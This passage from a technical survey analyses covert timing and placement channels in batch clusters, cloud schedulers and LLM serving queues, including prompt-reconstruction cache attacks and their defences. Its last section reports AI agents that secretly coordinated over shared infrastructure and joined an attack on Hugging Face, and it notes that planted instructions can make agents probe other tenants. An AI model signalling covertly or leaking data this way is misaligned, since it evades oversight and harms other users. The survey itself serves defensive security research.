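After removing the bursts, they split the remaining jobs into short and long waits at just 45 seconds, a threshold they chose to make the groups similar in size. An isolated probe would therefore face much less noise than the errors of 21 and 52 hours suggest. The remaining waits also carried information about other tenants in some partitions, as the October figures show:

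| Partition | Average occupancy when short-wait jobs arrived | Average occupancy when long-wait jobs arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with four V100 graphics processors | 61% | 89% |
| Machines with eight A100 graphics processors | 73% | 89% |
| Machines with four H100 graphics processors | 91% | 92% |
| Processors only | 78% | 77% |

A short wait was good evidence of a lighter load in the first two partitions, which emptied out at the weekend, but almost no evidence of one in the other two. The comparison covers all kinds of jobs, so a receiver who always submitted the same probe might do better, but nobody tested that.

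Bursts also make users recognisable. Garénaux and Bodin couldn't publish the records even with users' names replaced by codes, because some people's submission patterns are distinctive enough to identify them. An attacker who recovered only the timing and size of a rival's jobs might recognise the rival in the same way.

### When a predicted wait is itself a signal

Clusters increasingly offer users better wait predictions, which can reopen a storage channel that PrivateData closed. Lovell and colleagues built a tool for Anvil that takes the identifier of a waiting job and returns a prediction within seconds. Its most influential inputs include the processors that running jobs are using and the memory that waiting jobs have requested. A change in the prediction between two queries may therefore reflect other users' activity.

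A wait-time predictor can work without live data about other tenants. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a cluster that tells users their predicted turnaround time as soon as they submit a job. Its wait model uses the submission time, the resources requested and the choice of queue. Submission time matters most, and removing it lowered the model's accuracy score from 0.87 to 0.33. Identical requests submitted at the same moment would get the same prediction however full the cluster was, so the prediction can't reveal the current load. Retraining the model on recent jobs would, however, reveal some past activity.

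### The cost of a misread probe

Suppose a receiver submits one probe every ten minutes and misreads one in five, so that it takes a busy cluster for a quiet one, or the reverse, 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, each probe carries

C = 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits,

where h is the coin-toss entropy from the round-robin formula. Six probes an hour give about 1.7 bits an hour, and a 128-bit encryption key takes about 77 hours. The rate depends heavily on how often the receiver misreads a probe:

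| Probes misread | Bits per hour | Time for a 128-bit key | Time for one yes-or-no answer with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 30 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 | 40 hours | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 1.7 | 77 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 30% | 0.7 | 180 hours | 5 hours 10 minutes |

The last column assumes the sender repeats each answer and the receiver takes the majority value. With 20 percent errors, that takes 13 probes per bit. Sending a 128-bit key this way would be wasteful, because it would need 1,664 probes, or more than 11 days, and about one bit would still be wrong on average.

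The key times assume a more efficient code, but they are still slightly optimistic because they are based on capacity, a rate that codes can approach only for very long messages. A 128-bit key is short. At the 20 percent error rate, a standard approximation for short messages gives about 610 probes for a 1 percent chance of failure, which would take a little over 100 hours instead of 77.

The 20 percent figure is an assumption, since no study has measured the error rate of such a channel on a production cluster. Wait times on Anvil give a rough idea of how often false signals would occur. If the receiver counted any wait over ten minutes as a signal, and its probes fared like ordinary jobs, about 13 percent of probes would look like signals when the sender was idle. These errors would be concentrated on busy days, so neighbouring probes would often be wrong together. Sending the same bit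 repeatedly within two hours would help little if the cluster was busy all afternoon, so the sender would have to spread the repetitions over several days.

The rate of missed signals, the opposite error, depends on whether the sender can make the receiver wait. Jean Zay's processor-only partition has 720 machines with 40 cores each, 28,800 in total. At 78 percent occupancy, about 6,300 cores are free. To be sure of delaying a small probe, the sender might have to occupy nearly all of them, which would use about 1,050 core-hours every ten minutes. Sending a key in 77 hours takes about 460 probes, and if half of them needed a busy cluster, the sender would use more than 240,000 core-hours. On a partition that is already full, a few well-timed jobs might be enough.

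### Whether such channels are too slow to matter

At 1.7 bits an hour, the channel is too slow for large amounts of data: sending one megabyte would take more than 500 years. Programs on the same machine also have faster channels available. Maurice, Weber and colleagues report that channels through a processor's cache, a small memory that neighbouring programs share, can carry several hundred kilobits a second between separate virtual machines, which is enough to send a 128-bit key in less than a millisecond. A sender and receiver who share a machine would therefore have little reason to use the job queue.

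But the queue can connect tenants who never share a machine, and some useful messages are very short. Ullrich (2016), in *Geheime Kommunikation im Internet*, objects to ranking channels by capacity alone, because a single bit is sometimes enough and a fast channel is useless on a system with nothing sensitive to leak. Ullrich suggests asking what an adversary would learn and what advantage that would give. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company will bid for a contract, could be very valuable and would take a little over two hours to send in the 20 percent case.

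The lifetime of the secret matters as much as its length. If an operator replaces a 128-bit key every day, the pair can send only about 40 bits before the key expires, and guessing the other 88 is infeasible. If the key stays in use for a year, the pair has time to send all of it, which takes 77 hours. Replacing keys doesn't help protect a yes-or-no answer, which may stay valuable for months.

A signal telling a hidden program or another agent to start something is also one bit, but it is harder to send than an answer at an agreed time, because the receiver has to keep listening and must rarely mistake ordinary traffic for the signal. With the 13-probe majority rule, about 0.7 percent of quiet periods would look like a signal. The receiver checks about eleven periods a day, so it would start by mistake roughly once every two weeks. A longer signal would make mistakes rarer but take more time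 and more of the sender's jobs.

Maurice and colleagues note that earlier work on cache channels relied on contradictory assumptions, either that error-correcting codes would deal with the noise or that noise effectively prevented communication. Either could hold for a job queue, since a code can correct independent errors but can't help a receiver whose probes never wait.

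## Placement decisions as a signal

The scheduler's choice of machine for a probe job can depend on other tenants' jobs. Placement can therefore carry a signal even on a half-empty cluster, where jobs don't wait and so wait times carry no signal. Placement also determines which tenants share a machine and can use its faster hardware channels.

### Filter, score, choose

The scheduler in Kubernetes picks a machine for each job in two steps. It first filters out every machine that can't run the job, such as one with too little free memory or without a graphics processor the job needs. It then scores the remaining machines and picks the one with the highest score, choosing at random if several are tied. If no machine passes the filter, the job waits. *Repttack* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same design in OpenStack and OpenNebula, another open-source cloud platform.

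The score combines several rules. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduler Configuration*, the default rules favour machines with more free capacity and machines that already hold the job's container image. Other default rules handle users' requests to run certain jobs together (affinity) or apart (anti-affinity).

### How other tenants change the choice

Suppose three machines have 10, 8 and 6 free processor cores, and the scheduler sends each job to the machine with the most free cores. The receiver's one-core probe would go to the first machine. If another tenant submits a three-core job just beforehand, that job leaves the first machine with 7 free cores, so the probe goes to the second. Neither job has to wait, but the receiver can tell from the change of machine that something is using the first one.

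Operators can reverse this rule so that the scheduler picks the busiest machine that still has room. The probe then goes to the third machine whether or not the three-core job arrives first, and goes elsewhere only when that machine is full. Tight packing hides small changes in load from the receiver, but puts more tenants on the same machines.

Container images can leave a trace after a job ends. If a tenant runs a job from a public image, the machine may keep its copy for some time. The scheduler then scores that machine higher for the next job that uses the same image, whoever submits it.

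Affinity rules link tenants more directly. Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* explains that users can restrict where a job runs according to the labels on jobs already running on a machine. The scheduler also checks each new job against the anti-affinity rules of running jobs, and Kubernetes' *KEP-2249*, a design proposal, describes how such rules can extend to other teams' namespaces. One tenant's job can therefore keep another tenant's job off a machine. Google Cloud's *multitenancy overview* suggests using anti-affinity to keep tenants on separate machines. This protects them from each other's hardware channels, but a tenant whose jobs never land on a particular machine may infer that another tenant is using it.

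Serverless platforms send a request to a warm instance of the function when they can, to avoid a cold start, so a function that receives regular requests keeps running on the same few machines. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OpenWhisk scheduler derives an ordered list of machines from each function's identity and uses the first one with room. Reusing warm instances makes placement more regular, so a sudden move to the second machine on the list stands out.

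### At most log₂ N bits

If the receiver considers *N* machines equally likely before it submits a probe, seeing which one the scheduler chose gives it log₂ *N* bits, which is the most the probe's placement can reveal about other tenants. With 16 machines, that is four bits per probe, or at most 240 bits an hour at one probe a minute.

A real receiver would learn less, because other tenants cause only part of the variation in placement. If the scheduler picks one of 16 machines completely at random, the choice has four bits of entropy but reveals nothing about anyone else's jobs.

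Predictable placement also lowers the ceiling. Suppose a probe lands on its usual machine nine times in ten, and otherwise lands on one of the other 15 with equal probability. The entropy of its placement is then

h(0.1) + 0.1 × log₂ 15 ≈ 0.86 bits.

A deliberate sender would also have to control which machine the scheduler picks. To use all 16 values under the free-capacity rule, it would have to keep the other 15 machines busier than the one where it wanted the probe to land, and change this load pattern for every message. Other tenants' jobs would keep disrupting the pattern.

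Many cloud platforms conceal which machine a job is running on. If the receiver can tell only whether two probes ran on the same machine, comparing them gives at most one bit. But concealing a machine's name doesn't help much if the machine has other recognisable features. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, told machines apart on Cloud Run, Google's serverless platform, by estimating when each had last started up. They used a hardware clock that ordinary programs could read. In the platform's newer execution environment, which conceals the start-up time, they had to rely on small differences in clock speed. On average, two machines shared each measured speed, so a receiver would lose about one bit. Zhao and colleagues point out that modern processors can mask differences in clock speed for virtual machines without slowing them down.

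Their measurements also show how much predictable placement can reduce what an observer could learn from it. In a data centre where they found 474 machines, 800 copies of a function ran on just 75, and repeated launches from the same account used mostly the same machines. Seeing which of the 75 was running a particular copy would reveal at most 6.2 bits, compared with 8.9 bits if the copy could be on any of the 474.

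### When two tenants share a machine

Most published evidence concerns the other role of placement, putting two tenants on the same machine (co-location) so that they can use channels through shared hardware, such as the processor cache. These channels can work even if the scheduler's choice itself carries no information. The three main studies below measured how often an attacker could get onto a victim's machine, not how many bits the choice of machine carried. The figures in the previous section are therefore theoretical limits.

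AWS's *Tenant Isolation* warns that permissions, quotas and network rules don't prevent co-location. But co-location alone doesn't reveal a secret, because the attacker also needs a working hardware channel and a victim whose activity affects it.

### Placement requirements that users write

Fang and colleagues studied schedulers that let users write their own placement requirements. For two jobs with the same requirements, the scheduler's filter selects mostly the same machines, and identical preferences push the same machine towards the top of the ranking. An attacker who correctly guesses a victim's requirements can copy them and have a good chance of running on the same machine. The researchers called this a replication attack, or Repttack.

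The attack was tested on a simulated cluster of 100 machines and on a 40-machine Kubernetes cluster on CloudLab, a research testbed. A single attacking job reached the victim's machine up to about half the time in simulation and up to 60 percent of the time on the real cluster. With five attacking jobs, the success rate was as high as 80 percent.

Affinity was the feature responsible. Success rates rose as users added more affinity rules, whereas a 16-fold change in the processor, memory or disk space requested changed the rate by no more than 5 percent. These experiments used randomly generated requirements, and the attacker copied the victim's exactly, so the success rates assume a correct guess and don't measure how often a real attacker would make one.

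Fang and colleagues proposed making the filter occasionally ignore a requirement at random. In one simulation, skipping 5 percent of the checks cut the success rate from 50 percent to around 10 percent. But only about 55 percent of jobs then got a machine that met all their requirements. The researchers considered this acceptable, but it would be a serious drawback on a cluster where users had good reasons for their requirements. The scheduler also can't ignore requirements that a job needs to run at all.

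Another proposed defence, moving running jobs between machines, made the problem worse if the scheduler still followed users' requirements. The scheduler kept choosing from the same short lists of machines, so attackers and victims spent more time on the same machine. Moving jobs to any machine in the cluster lowered the attackers' success rate but broke more of the users' requirements.

An alternative is to let the operator write the rules. Rossi, Facchinetti and colleagues, in *Secure Kubernetes Workload Deployment with Automated Enforcement of Cluster-Defined Policies*, built a system that adds the operator's placement rules to each job and rejects jobs that conflict with them. The extra checks took between 1 and 2 milliseconds per job in tests with 1,000 simulated machines. The larger drawback is that dividing a cluster into many security categories leaves some machines idle while others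 are full. Rossi and colleagues did not test the system against Repttack, and tenants in the same category could still share a machine.

Fang and colleagues ran their attack only on clusters they had set up themselves, so no cloud provider had to respond. The two later studies tested commercial services.

### Load balancing on Google Cloud Run

Unlike Kubernetes, Cloud Run itself chooses where to place users' functions. Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to place each account's functions on a particular set of machines, and that different accounts usually had different sets, which gave tenants some accidental protection. When the researchers launched 4,800 function instances from one account without trying to influence their placement, none shared a machine with the victim's instances in four of six combinations of victim account and data centre. In the other two, the accounts' usual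 machines happened to overlap, and the attacker's instances shared machines with 81 to 100 percent of the victim's.

The load balancer weakened this protection. When demand for a function stayed high, Cloud Run placed some of its instances outside the account's usual set of machines. An attacker could create that demand and spread over more than half of the machines in each data centre. The table gives the average share of victim instances that then had an attacker instance on the same machine:

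| Data centre | Machines found | First victim account | Second victim account |
|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 61.3% | 90.0% |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers owned all three accounts, so they could check the results from both sides. They confirmed co-location by testing whether instances interfered with each other through shared hardware, which is stronger evidence than matching clock readings. An attack cost $23 to $27 on average. In the newer execution environment, the shares were lower but still ranged from 41 to 97 percent.

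Zhao and colleagues found that matching the victim's configuration gave the attacker no significant advantage, and contrasted this with Repttack. The results can be reconciled because Zhao and colleagues varied processor and memory sizes, which also made little difference in Fang and colleagues' tests, while Repttack depends on affinity rules.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classified the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. The service's placement rules and defences may have changed since the measurements were taken.

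### Four serverless schedulers and Azure Functions

In December 2025, Shao and colleagues compared four scheduling policies, first on a simulated cluster of 1,000 machines and then on a real cluster of 50. Each policy exposes tenants in a different way:

| Policy | Where a function runs | What exposes tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On a randomly chosen machine for each request | Every tenant eventually visits most machines |
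| Helper, modelled on Cloud Run | On a preferred machine, with more machines under heavy demand | Busy functions spread out |
| OpenWhisk | On the first machine with room in the function's own list | Different functions spread out, even if one user owns them all |
| PASch | On a machine associated with the software packages it needs | Functions with the same packages tend to run together |

The PASch scheduler places functions that use the same packages on the same machine, so that they can share files already there. This optimisation can help an attacker who knows about it. In the simulation, an attacker who knew which packages the victim used succeeded almost every time. Attacks designed for other schedulers never succeeded against PASch, because its placements were too regular for them to reach the victim by chance.

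Shao and colleagues also found that a fully random scheduler is unsafe, which seems to contradict the case for randomness in Repttack. The explanation lies in how often the scheduler makes a random choice. If it places every request independently on one of *N* machines, and old instances stay in memory, the average number of machines that an attacker and a victim share is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵃ] × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵛ],

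where *a* and *v* are the numbers of requests each has made. With 100 machines and 100 requests each, both tenants visit about 63 machines, and they have about 40 in common. A scheduler that reused the victim's first instance would keep the victim on one machine. Occasional randomness makes it harder to target a particular machine, but a fresh random choice for every request spreads both tenants across the cluster.

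On the 50-machine cluster, the attacker shared a machine with about half of the victim's instances under most of the schedulers. Attacks that simply spread functions widely were wasteful, though, because fewer than one attacker placement in ten led to co-location in most of those tests.

The researchers then tested Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless platform. It kept functions from the same application together but placed different applications on different machines. It didn't confine an account to a fixed set of machines, so one account could spread widely. In each of five trials against a victim account that the researchers also controlled, the attacker shared a machine with at least one victim instance. On average, the attacker covered 230 machines and shared a machine with 1.8 victim instances. All the Azure experiments together cost less than $25.

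The evidence of co-location is less direct here than in the Cloud Run study. Shao and colleagues counted two instances as sharing a machine if their clock readings were close enough. They checked this method by comparing pairs of functions they expected to run together with pairs they expected to run apart, but they did not test for interference between instances.

Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and said it already had defences against side channels. Such defences could make co-location much less useful to an attacker. Shao and colleagues reply that these defences do not address the scheduling problem itself.

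### Keeping users apart with Double-Dip

Shao and colleagues designed a scheduler called Double-Dip to make co-location rarer without giving every user dedicated machines. When a user submits a function, the scheduler first looks for a machine that already serves that user and has room. If there isn't one, it picks the machine with the fewest different users among those with enough capacity. A user's functions therefore stay together, and new users go to empty machines while any remain.

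In a simulation with 100 machines, each attacking account made ten attempts to reach one victim. Double-Dip greatly reduced the attackers' chance of success compared with the Cloud Run-like Helper policy:

| Attacking accounts | Success rate under Helper | Success rate under Double-Dip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 20.3% |
| 30 | 100% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 30.6% |

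The remaining success rate is hard to interpret. If the scheduler followed its rule exactly and nobody else used the cluster, fifty attackers and one victim would fit on 100 machines without sharing. Background users may have occupied the other machines, in which case the success rate depends heavily on how many of these users there were.

In tests on a 50-machine cluster, Double-Dip used warm instances slightly less often than Helper and more often than OpenWhisk. The difference from Helper was only 0.39 percent with 50 users and 5,000 requests, but it was larger with fewer users and requests. The tests did not measure how long requests waited or how much capacity went unused.

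*Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) later simulated a cluster with 512 machines and about 200 tenants and found no co-location under Double-Dip. Cold starts were about as rare as under Helper and OpenWhisk. The lack of co-location is weaker support for Double-Dip than it appears, because the cluster had more than twice as many machines as tenants. The paper also describes Double-Dip as avoiding machines that recently served the same tenant, the opposite of the original rule, so it is unclear whether the simulation tested the same scheduler.

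Double-Dip can't guarantee separation, as its designers acknowledge. When there are more active users than machines, some users have to share. An attacker can make this happen sooner by opening more accounts, since the scheduler treats each account as a separate user. Once no machines are empty, the rule sends new accounts to machines with only one user, and the victim may be on one of them.

The scheduler also has to place each function without knowing what will arrive next. Suppose two machines each have room for three functions. Users A and B submit one function each and get separate machines, and then user C submits two, which the scheduler places on A's machine. If A now submits a second function, it has to go to B's machine because the first is full, so A shares with both B and C. If the scheduler had placed A and B together at the start, C would have had a machine to itself. The designers'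 proof that the algorithm minimises sharing shows only that each decision adds as little sharing as possible at the time.

Double-Dip reduces co-location, but its choice of machine can still reveal information about other users. It places a user's next function on one of the user's existing machines if any has room. Otherwise, it picks the machine with the fewest users among those with room, so the choice depends on where everyone else is running. If the user already shares a machine, a neighbour's growing load can also push the next function elsewhere, and the user can notice the move.

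## Queues for AI model requests and agent tasks

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out work, usually depends on two queues. An orchestrator holds work in the task queue until an agent is free to take it. The model server, which runs the language model, has its own queue for requests. While working on a task, an agent sends a request each time it needs the model to read something or decide what to do next.

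The task queue behaves like the job queues already described, and it carries signals slowly when tasks take ten minutes. The model server's queue moves faster because most requests take seconds, and delays there also delay the task queue. If a task needs 40 model requests and each waits half a second longer than usual, the task ends 20 seconds late and the next task starts late. A tenant can therefore delay work in a task queue it has no access to, as long as that work uses the same model server.

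### How continuous batching works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The server first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, then generates the rest one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every new token, it keeps intermediate results for each token in the graphics processor's memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows as the answer gets longer.

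Older servers ran requests in fixed batches, so short answers had to wait for the longest one in the batch. Modern servers use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave between steps. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, examined ten common servers and found that all of them work in steps and admit requests in order of arrival by default. A typical step goes like this:

1. Each request that is already generating an answer gets room for one more token.
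2. A prompt that the server has only partly processed gets as much of the remaining room as it needs.
3. The scheduler admits waiting requests in order of arrival until the step is full or memory runs out.
4. The processor runs the step. Finished requests leave and free their memory, and the next step begins.

vLLM, a popular open-source server, processes up to 2,048 tokens per step by default, and a full step takes about 156 milliseconds on the hardware Sun and Xiao used. Suppose 48 requests are generating answers when a 5,000-token prompt reaches the front of the queue. The prompt takes up 2,000 tokens of the first step, 2,000 of the second and 1,000 of the third. A request right behind it can't start until the third step, about 0.3 seconds later than it otherwise would.

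A long answer delays others much less than a long prompt, because it takes up only one token per step. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested this on a vLLM server that ran 16 requests at a time. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were designed to produce extremely long answers, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token. The paper proves that one such request adds at most

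T/B

to another user's average wait, where T is the time the server needs to process the long request's prompt and B is the number of requests it can run together. The length of the answer doesn't matter. The proof assumes that memory is free and that the load is below a fraction 1 − 1/B of capacity, or about 94 percent with 16 requests.

Long answers do increase the time between tokens, because each step has to read the KV cache of every running request and so takes longer as total memory use rises. In the same test, the time per token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7 percent. Wang and colleagues found that this time grew almost linearly with the server's total memory use, and that an ordinary user could estimate it from the gaps between tokens in their own answers. A model request can therefore reveal other tenants' load even if it never waits in the queue.

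### When memory runs out

Long answers delay other requests much more once KV caches fill the memory. The first request in the queue may then need more memory than is free. If the scheduler strictly follows arrival order, smaller requests have to wait behind it even if they would fit, which is called head-of-line blocking.

Suppose a server divides its memory into 9,200 blocks of 16 tokens each, and running requests occupy 9,000 of them. The first request in the queue has a 4,800-token prompt, which needs 300 blocks, but only 200 are free. The 20 short requests behind it need five blocks each, so all 20 would fit, but none can start until another 100 blocks are free. If a running request with a long answer holds those blocks for another 30 seconds, all 21 queued requests wait 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that every later request waits at least until there is enough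 memory for the first one.

The scheduler could let small requests go ahead of a large one, as backfill does on a batch cluster, but a steady stream of them might keep the large one waiting indefinitely. It can also preempt a running request to free its memory. To resume that request, the server has to either copy its cache back from ordinary memory or recompute it, and recomputing takes time roughly proportional to the square of the request's length. When memory is nearly full, a few extra tokens from one tenant can therefore cause a long delay for another.

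In Wang and colleagues' tests, deliberately keeping a server near this limit made other users wait up to 742 times as long for their first token. The researchers were studying how to disrupt a service, so they didn't measure how much information such delays could carry. A receiver could easily tell a wait of tens of seconds from one of a fraction of a second, but every other user of the server could notice the delay too.

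### Fair shares counted in tokens

The number of requests a tenant sends is a poor measure of how much of the server it uses, because one request may need a thousand times as many tokens as another. Token-based fair queueing counts tokens instead. The simplest token-based scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens it has processed for each tenant, and next admits a request from the waiting tenant with the lowest total. Wang and colleagues cite a scheduler called VTC that uses fair queueing to divide a model server equally among users.

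Token-based fair queueing limits how long one tenant can delay another. Suppose a sender queues 100 prompts of 2,000 tokens each on the vLLM server above, which processes about 13,000 prompt tokens a second. If the server handled requests in order of arrival, a probe sent after them would wait about 15 seconds. Under token-based fair queueing, a receiver with a lower token total goes next and waits at most about 0.15 seconds while the server finishes the prompt already in progress. As with round robin, the receiver can no longer measure the length of the sender's queue but can still tell whether the sender is active.

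Past use also affects scheduling, so heavy users learn more about light users than light users learn about them, as under fair-share accounting. Fair queueing controls only which requests start, so one tenant's long answers can still fill the memory or slow token generation for everyone.

For agents, the effect depends on whether the server keeps a total for each agent or for each account. If each agent has its own total, a user can get a larger share by starting more agents. If all the agents in an account share one total, heavy use by one delays the others, even if the operator wants to keep them isolated. These effects follow from the rule, but no study in this section measured how much information they leak.

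Other schedulers order requests by predicted answer length. Serving short requests first lowers the average wait but can leave long ones waiting a long time. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) approximates the wait for long requests as 1/(1 − ρ) times the wait for short ones, where ρ is the server's load. That is five times as long at 80 percent load and ten times at 90 percent. Information would flow mainly from tenants with short requests to tenants with long ones, as it does from high to low priority.

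Zhang and colleagues propose running one long request that has waited too long after every *k* short ones. This protects long requests but doesn't ensure that tenants are treated equally. It also makes the start time of a delayed long request depend on how many short requests other tenants have sent.

### When cached text decides the order

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an agent's standing instructions. A server can keep the KV cache for that text and avoid recomputing it when another request begins the same way. Some schedulers also run the waiting requests with the longest cached openings first. SGLang, another open-source server, offers this policy. It makes good use of the cache, but it also makes the order of service depend on what other tenants have sent.

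If a tenant submits several requests together and one finishes ahead of its turn, its opening text was probably already in the cache, which suggests that someone else had recently sent the same text. The tenant can infer this from the order in which the requests finish, without measuring time. This kind of queue can therefore reveal what other tenants wrote, whereas an ordinary job queue can reveal when and how much they work.

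The PromptPeek attack was demonstrated in 2025. According to Sun and Xiao, it reconstructs another tenant's prompt token by token from the order in which responses return, and it works only if the scheduler favours requests with the longest cached opening. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested OptiLeak, a newer attack that uses the same signal. On an SGLang server without defences, OptiLeak recovered 68 to 82 percent of the sensitive tokens, depending on the model, with up to 10,000 candidates tried for each. The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which made the order easier to read than it would be on a busy service.

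An operator can remove the order signal by serving requests in the order they arrive. Requests with cached openings would still finish sooner, so the delay signal would remain.

### Hiding order and delay separately

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's defence, keeps the server's cache-first order and changes only the time at which responses are sent. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening text, and by default it starts delaying responses when a second continuation quickly follows the first. It holds each response to that opening until the first token arrives about as late as it would on a slow request with nothing cached. The rest of the answer is delayed by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change.

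Mirage handles the order of responses separately. When several requests with the same sensitive opening are running, it holds their responses until no new ones have arrived for a short time, then releases them in random order. With this defence in place, OptiLeak recovered nothing from any of the three models.

Those results also came from a server running one request at a time. In a further test, with up to 16 requests at once and other users' traffic in the background, the order-based attack failed on all 120 targets. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.5 percent. A classifier that examined the timing of whole responses scored 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

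Yan and Zhang also measured the wait for the first token when 64 legitimate tenants shared one sensitive opening text:

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate cache for each tenant | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| Sharing blocked for sensitive text only | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

At the higher rate, the two defences that restrict sharing made the server process the same opening text repeatedly, so its queue grew. Mirage avoided this, but it can misclassify popular text as an attack. In a stress test where all users shared one count, Mirage delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests. Giving each user a separate count eliminated these delays in a simulation.

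### Where the saved time goes

When a request uses cached text, the requests behind it also finish sooner. Sun and Xiao found that, on an otherwise idle vLLM server, skipping 1,024 tokens of work for one request made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Each gets the full saving because it would otherwise have had to wait for the skipped work.

A tenant can learn whether a text was cached by timing unrelated requests queued behind it. This works even when the server processes requests in the order they arrive, because a work-conserving scheduler starts the next request as soon as it can.

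Sun and Xiao measured the signal by the attacker's advantage, which is the chance that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of the same answer when it isn't. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means the attacker is always right. When they replayed real traffic at up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the server had sometimes discarded the victim's text to make room.

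Hiding only the speed of the request that used the cache left the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Sun and Xiao don't list Mirage among the defences, but their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage holds a finished response while the processor moves on to the next request. This is why it performed well at 16 requests per second, but the requests behind the held one still start early.

Random delays would have to be very long to hide this effect. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time saved, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

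Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defence. A tenant can benefit from other tenants' cached text only through effects it can observe, such as a faster response, and those effects can also leak information about that text. If the system leaks nothing, a tenant within ordinary rate limits gains nothing from text that others cached. If the system may leak a small amount ε, the benefit from text written by *k* other accounts is at most proportional to *k*ε.

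The operator can still save energy by skipping the work and leaving the processor idle for as long as the work would have taken. But it can't know exactly how long that would have been, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit. On a busy server, these margins could add up to more time than the cached text saved.

### Isonomy and commercial services

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) presents a defence for services where tenants can't detect each other's load. In these services, the timing of requests queued behind a cached one reveals nothing useful, so Isonomy only has to hide the time the cache saves on the cached request itself. It estimates when the first token would have been ready if no other tenant's text had been in the cache, and releases the token around that time.

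One version predicts the release time from the queue. In the other, the scheduler reserves room for the work that the cache let a request skip and, where possible, fills it with work from requests further back in the queue. The request that used the cache then gets no faster, and the saved time goes to whichever request fills the gap.

Isonomy also accounts for placement. In a cluster of several model servers, the scheduler often sends a request to the server that already holds its opening text, and otherwise to the least busy one, so a cached request may join a different queue than it would if uncached. Isonomy bases its estimate on the server the scheduler would have chosen without the hidden text. In a test where a second server had just rejoined the cluster, the upper limit on the attacker's advantage was 0.433 for a defence that ignored placement. For Isonomy's prediction version it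 was 0.074, which is within measurement noise.

At full load on two machines, the prediction version kept about 98 percent of the throughput of a fully shared cache. A separate cache for each account kept 95 percent, or 80 percent when more of the repeated text came from other accounts. Sun and Xiao warn that any counter that discounts cached tokens must also ignore the hidden savings, because a token-based fair queue could otherwise reveal them through a tenant's place in line.

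Sun and Xiao tested whether tenants of commercial services can detect each other's load, using one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent prompts of about 100,000 tokens or more and looked for extra delay in short requests sent at nearly the same time. The long prompts clearly delayed their own first tokens, but the researchers found no effect on the short requests beyond measurement noise. The upper limits on the advantage were between 0.019 and 0.037 for a single short request. Comparing groups of 20 short requests gave looser limits of 0.051 to 0.148.

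These limits suggest that a covert channel through such a service would be very slow. Suppose the receiver uses one short request to guess whether the sender has just submitted a long prompt. With an advantage of 0.037 and equal rates of false positives and false negatives, the receiver would be right 51.9 percent of the time, and each guess would carry about 0.001 bits. Sending a 128-bit key would take about 130,000 guesses, and the sender's prompts would total more than six billion tokens. At the loosest limit, an advantage of 0.148, the key would still take about 8,000 groups of 20 requests. Because these are upper limits, the real channel could be weaker or absent.

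Large services probably hide load well because they spread requests over many machines, so two tenants rarely share a queue. A company that runs its own model on one machine lacks this protection, and its setup is closer to that of the laboratory tests in which unrelated requests revealed cached text.

### What is known about agents

Sun and Xiao chose to isolate every request, even within one account, partly because of agents. Agents send requests that nobody reviews, and instructions hidden in a document can make an agent probe other people's requests while it handles private data.

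Agents have already used shared infrastructure to communicate without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

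The agents used the shared repository that supplied their software packages as a message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that the repository did not keep users' activity separate, so agents could notice each other's downloads before they exchanged any messages. The downloads were a side channel, and the message board was a covert storage channel.

The incident shows that agents may find and use shared infrastructure to coordinate, but it is not evidence that they signal through queues. The messages were stored text, which carries far more information than delays do, so these agents had no need for a timing channel. Investigators could also read the stored text, whereas a queue channel would leave only ordinary-looking requests and start times. None of the studies or investigations described here reports a measured case of agents signalling through waits.

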